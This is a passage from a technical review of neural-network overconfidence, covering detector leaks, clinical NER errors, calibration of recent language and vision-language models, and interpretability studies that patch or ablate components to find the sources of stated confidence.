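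| A classifier in step 4 that separates two collections of the same classes equally well | The classifier recognises the collection | Use unfamiliar images from the same source as the familiar ones |

The first fault is easy to commit. Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the unfamiliar class, and found an AUROC of 32.6%. But the network had trained on memos, and the documents used to fit the detector also included them, so the detector rated memos as familiar. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

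Balachandran then created 20 such leaks deliberately in image classifiers. Removing the leaked class from the data used to fit the distance scores raised the better score's AUROC from between 25% and 78% to between 81% and 100%, without retraining the network. A simpler rule flags any case where a linear classifier reaches 95% and the distance scores stay below 65%. It caught 18 of the 20 leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests, on the pair of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, whose features are separable but hard to tell apart by distance.

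### The same causes in clinical text

In *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction*, Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka (2026) use the 2021 list of causes to explain confident mistakes by a language network that finds medical terms in doctors' notes. They repeat the conclusion, drawn from small image datasets, that overlap matters more than extrapolation, but they don't measure each cause's share of the errors in their own network.

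Their example is the abbreviation "ER". In a sentence about breast cancer it means oestrogen receptor, a biomarker that the network should extract. In a sentence about a patient admitted with chest pain it means emergency room, but the network labelled it a biomarker with a probability of 0.999. The probabilities the network gave the surrounding words were a clue to the error. In the breast cancer sentence, it gave the word "positive" a 0.048 probability of belonging to the same term as "ER", while in the chest pain sentence it gave the other words almost none.

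Jiwani and colleagues trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to recognise false extractions from such patterns of probabilities. They tested it on MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. These are the shares of correct and false extractions that each filter removed:

| Kind of term | Threshold on confidence: correct, false | Decision tree: correct, false |
|---|---|---|
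| Biomarkers | 6%, 0% | 6%, 88% |
| Surgery | 1%, 32% | 2%, 55% |
| Drug names | 2%, 24% | 1%, 47% |
| Tumours | 0%, 41% | 2%, 87% |

The tree learned from false extractions that clinical experts had labelled, so it corresponds to the supervised classifier in step 4 rather than a density score. Its success shows that the network's outputs for neighbouring words contain information that the confidence for a single word lacks. It doesn't show whether the features of "ER" meaning "emergency room" lie inside or outside the biomarker cluster. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the false "ER" fell in a sparse region near the cluster's edge, so a density score might catch it, but the plot discards most dimensions and isn't conclusive.

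## Finding the components that raise confidence in language models

The tests described so far compare a network's inputs, features and outputs without changing the network. In language models, researchers have also altered individual parts of the network to see which ones raise its confidence.

### Answer probability and stated confidence

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Like an image classifier, it ends with logits and a softmax, but with one logit for every token in its vocabulary. If a prompt lists four options and asks for a letter, the model becomes a classifier with four classes. The answer probability of an option is its share of the probability that the model gives to all four letters:

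P(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D))

Suppose the model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.42, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02, and spreads the other 0.40 over the rest of its vocabulary. The answer probabilities are then 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. Applying the softmax to the four logits alone would give the same numbers, so temperature scaling works here as it does for images.

A model can also state its confidence, for example by writing "90". That number is another predicted token, with its own softmax. A probability of 0.99 on the token "90" means only that the model is almost certain to write "90". Temperature never changes the top token, so a model that always writes the top token will state the same confidence at any temperature.

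When a language model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer is hard to interpret. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C becomes very probable as the next token. The probability then mostly reflects agreement with what the model just wrote.

### How well calibrated are recent models?

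The most recent of these measurements concern stated confidence. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Each model judged 198 portraits as real or AI-made and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers tested 14 models in June 2026 and five new releases about four weeks later. These are the results for five of them:

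| Model | Tested | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-4-maverick | June | 58.3% | +29 points |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | June | 86.7% | −3.3 |
| gpt-5.5 | June | 87.1% | −6.8 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | July | 92.8% | +0.1 |
| claude-fable-5 | July | 88.6% | −5.7 |

Eleven of the 14 June models were overconfident. The July models ranged from 5.7 points underconfident to 3.3 points overconfident. In three of them, confidence also differed more between right and wrong answers. Confidence for gpt-5.6-luna was 12.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, compared with 7.8 points for the best June model.

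A gap near zero can hide errors that cancel. With real and AI-made portraits equally common, gpt-5.6-sol's accuracy on each kind implies that about 98% of its "AI" answers and 88% of its "real" answers were right. If its stated confidence had always been 93%, it would have been too low for the first group and too high for the second.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

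To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked the models to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. Mortality tables gave the true probability. The models' confidence changed less than the difficulty did. When a guess had to fall within one year, their average stated probability was 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. When it had to fall within 20 years, their average was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%.

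### What training after pre-training does

Pre-training uses cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities. Later training often rewards good answers instead, and this can make answer probabilities too high. Suppose answer A is right on 60% of questions of some kind and B on the other 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Now suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that chooses A with probability q earns an average of

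0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q = 1, so the reward favours complete certainty even though A is right only 60% of the time. Developers often also penalise large departures from the pre-trained model, which can keep q below 1.

Michael and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings may also raise a model's stated confidence, if people prefer confident-sounding answers. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, cite earlier studies in which such training worsened overconfidence, but neither group measured a model before and after the training.

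Some models are well calibrated after later training. In the age-at-death test, the five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that training to reason improved calibration.

### How patching and attribution work

A language model consists of layers that each contain attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token's activations separately. Each of these components adds its output to a running total, and the last layer computes the logits from the final total. Activation patching tests whether one component affects confidence:

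1. Run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different confidence.
2. Save the component's output from the low-confidence run.
3. Repeat the high-confidence run with the saved output in place of the component's own.
4. Measure how far confidence falls.

This needs a separate run for every component, and many more to test the connections between components. Zhao and colleagues counted 527,743 possible connections in one small model. Attribution estimates all the effects at once, using the slope of the confidence measure with respect to each output:

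effect ≈ (output in the high run − output in the low run) × slope

The estimate can be wrong when the slope changes between the component's outputs in the two runs. Suppose the confidence measure equals the component's output up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger outputs. If the output is 3 in the high run and 0 in the low run, patching lowers the measure by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so attribution gives an effect of zero. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two outputs. With points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the average slope is 0.2 and the estimated effect is 0.6. With more points, the estimate approaches 1.

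### Earlier work on entropy neurons

In 2024, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues described neurons that regulate the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities. These neurons mostly change the activation vector in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits, the last layer's outputs. But they also make the vector longer, and a normalisation step then divides it by its size, which shrinks all the logits.

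For example, suppose the part of the vector that the last layer uses has length 3 and the ignored part has length 4, for a total length of 5. Dividing by the total gives the used part a length of 0.60. If the ignored part doubles to 8, the used part shrinks to 0.35, which has the same effect on the logits as a temperature of 1.7. This mechanism changes token probabilities, but it doesn't explain why a model writes "90" as its confidence after a wrong answer.

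### A circuit for stated confidence

Zhao and colleagues looked for the components behind high stated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered factual questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt with the correct answer in its place. They measured the model's preference for high numbers as the average logit of numbers from 70 to 99 minus that of numbers from 0 to 30, and kept the cases where the correct answer sharply reduced this preference.

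The researchers used attribution to rank the components on three question sets. In each model, any two sets shared at least eight of their top ten components. In Llama, seven components were in the top ten for all three sets. Some of this overlap may be unimportant, because several early MLP blocks ranked highly but had no effect when the researchers patched them one at a time.

Most of the components that had an effect were in the middle and late layers. Removing the top 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

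The circuit seems to raise confidence in whatever the model itself answered, and it doesn't detect whether that answer is correct. In Qwen, replacing the model's wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer reduced the preference by 7.7, almost as much as replacing it with the correct answer, which reduced it by 8.5. The same ten components ranked highest in both cases.

The researchers then tried to correct the stated confidence. They averaged the difference between the top ten components' outputs under the two prompts, and subtracted a fraction of that average while the model rated its confidence. With the best fraction, ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, and from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

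ECE alone doesn't show whether confidence fell more on wrong answers than on right ones. The Brier score can help, because always stating a confidence equal to the accuracy a would give a score of a(1 − a). We can estimate the accuracy from the paper's temperature-scaling results, since a temperature can't move a stated confidence from above 50% to below it. If nearly all the numbers were above 50%, the remaining ECEs of 0.302, 0.304 and 0.245 imply accuracies of about 20%, 20% and 26%:

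| Model and questions | Brier score before | After the best correction | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.495 | 0.146 | 0.16 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.16 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.453 | 0.199 | 0.19 |

NQOpen contains questions that people typed into Google. On these estimates, the correction did little better than replacing every stated confidence with the average accuracy, and in one case it did slightly worse. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from lowering confidence generally. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to the stated confidence, also gave a lower ECE than the correction in all four settings the researchers compared. They present the intervention as evidence about the mechanism, not as the best way to calibrate a model.

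### Attention heads and confident errors

*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, October 2026) uses answer probabilities instead. It reports results for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers used up to 40 examples per set, sorted by whether the answer was right and whether its confidence was at least 0.5.

For each group, they attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and trained the gates to reproduce the model's own answers. They ran two versions of the training, one favouring closed gates and the other open ones, and counted a head as supporting the group's answers if its gate stayed open in both.

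CoCHI combines the heads that support confident errors with those that don't support confident right answers, then switches off the eight or ten highest-ranked heads. With CoCHI, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU was 0.049, compared with 0.057 after temperature scaling. Accuracy stayed at about 60%.

The researchers also switched off other sets of heads:

| Heads switched off, Llama on MMLU | Accuracy | ECE |
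|---|---|---|
| All heads that support confident errors | 20.4% | 0.475 |
| A random set of matching size | 21.1% | 0.433 |
| CoCHI's selection | 61.2% | 0.049 |

Removing the first set of heads lowered accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, as removing random heads did. If the first set specifically produced confident errors, removing it should have reduced those errors and left most of the right answers intact. The gates may have selected heads that the model needs for any answer, since even a confident wrong answer requires reading the question and choosing a letter.

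CoCHI's much better result came from a small set of heads, whose size the researchers chose by searching for the lowest ECE with little loss of accuracy. A fair control would run the same search on random sets of heads.

CoCHI also reduced calibration error more on hesitant right answers than on confident wrong ones. Some of the improvement in both groups could come just from how the answers were selected. If you pick the most confident wrong answers and then disturb the model at random, their average confidence will tend to fall. Hesitant right answers will tend to become more confident for the same reason.

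### Features that express uncertainty

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, studied smaller units in Qwen3-4B. They used transcoders, which imitate an MLP block using many features, only a few of which are active at once. In their test stories, an object is in one of three boxes. The model should say that the object "is" in a box if the story rules out the other two, and that it "might" be there if the story rules out only one of them.

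The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the uncertain stories when it answered in words, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its certainty from 1 to 5. From stories that the model had answered correctly, the researchers picked 20 features that were more active under uncertainty and also pushed the output towards words like "might". They then amplified these features on stories where the model had been wrongly certain:

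| Way of expressing uncertainty | Errors tested | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

Suppressing the 20 features on stories the model had correctly called uncertain reduced its success from 99% to zero, while suppressing random features had no effect. This is strong evidence that the features cause the cautious wording, at least in these stories.

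Mazzaccara and colleagues attribute the failure on ratings to saturation, because the model already gave the rating 5 an average probability of 0.95. But in the wording test, amplification raised the average probability of an uncertain answer from 0.11 to 0.95. An equally strong effect against the rating 5 would have cut its probability from 0.95 to about 0.11. Averages hide differences between stories, but a likelier explanation is that amplifying these features raises the probability of words like "might" much more than that of lower ratings.

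The 94% success rate also covers only errors, because the researchers didn't amplify the features on correct answers. The same change could make the model say "might" when the story proves the answer. In a second task, about which events are possible, they amplified the features for every question. The answers became less certain for both probable and improbable events, but the shift was larger for improbable ones.

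### A signal spread over many features

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to tell the right answers from the wrong ones using the models' activations. The probes reached an AUROC of 80% to 97%.

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. In GPT-2, the smallest of the models tested, no single feature explained more than 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained over 35%.

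This suggests that the signal is spread over many features, but the comparison favors the probe. A probe can combine every dimension of the activations, so it does better than one feature. For example, twenty uncorrelated features that each explained 2% would together explain 40%. The autoencoder also came from a middle layer, while GPT-2's best probe used the last layer.

A signal spread over many features can still occupy few dimensions, because a single direction can be a weighted sum of all those features. Across the 11 models, the best probes used only two to eight dimensions.

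The result doesn't contradict the findings about circuits, because correctness and stated confidence are different quantities. In Qwen2-7B, a score based on the activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. When Cho and colleagues asked the model whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as the score, the AUROC was 48%. On three ordinary question sets, the two AUROCs were within about three points of each other. On misconceptions, the activations can therefore contain information about correctness that the probability of "yes" doesn't reflect.

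Cho and colleagues also changed the activations along the probe's direction while the model answered 617 held-out questions. Pushing them one way raised the error rate from 56% to 61%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 52%. Changing them along random directions moved the error rate by less than a point. The probe's direction therefore affects answers, but the experiment didn't measure confidence. A probe trained on TruthfulQA worked poorly on other question sets, with average AUROCs of 39% to 66%, so its direction may be partly specific to TruthfulQA's questions.

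### What would show that a component causes overconfidence

Almost any damage to a network can change its confidence. To show that particular components cause confident errors, intervening on them should have a larger effect than making the same change to random components, chosen by the same search. Accuracy should stay the same, since a model reduced to guessing may also become less confident. The effect should hold on questions that were not used to choose the components or the strength of the intervention. Confidence should also fall more on wrong answers than on right answers that began with similar confidence.

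| Study | Random control | Accuracy | Held-out questions | Wrong answers compared with right ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | None for the correction | Unchanged, because the model had already answered | Partly, as the test data included examples used to design the correction | Little sign of a selective effect in three settings |
| Ren and colleagues | Random heads, but not through the same search | About the same | Yes | Larger improvement on hesitant right answers |
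| Mazzaccara and colleagues | Suppressing random features had no effect | Higher on the uncertain stories | Errors, but from the same kinds of story | Certain stories not tested with amplification |
| Cho and colleagues | Random directions had almost no effect | Changed, as intended | Yes | Confidence not measured |

None of the four studies meets every condition. Mazzaccara and colleagues come closest, with their work on cautious wording, and Zhao and colleagues make a good case that the components they identified help produce high stated numbers. The evidence that separate components produce confident errors is much weaker.

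### Extrapolation or feature overlap?

None of these experiments distinguishes softmax extrapolation from feature overlap. Switching off a head changes the features that reach the last layer. If confidence then falls, the head may have been pushing the features far from every class boundary or moving them into the region where confident right answers lie.

The best probe for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 94%. The limit derived earlier implies that the total variation distance between the activations for right and wrong answers is at least 0.65, so the two distributions don't fully overlap. But this probe used layer 20 of 28, and later layers could merge activations that were separate at layer 20. The probe also distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which is not the same as distinguishing familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

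A direct test could compare questions about real people with similar questions about invented ones. Researchers would first check whether the final-layer features of confident answers about invented people lie inside the clusters formed by right answers about real people. They would then patch a component and measure the features again. If the features started inside a cluster and moved out as confidence fell, the component was contributing to overlap. If they started outside the clusters, far from any boundary, and moved towards one, it was contributing to extrapolation.
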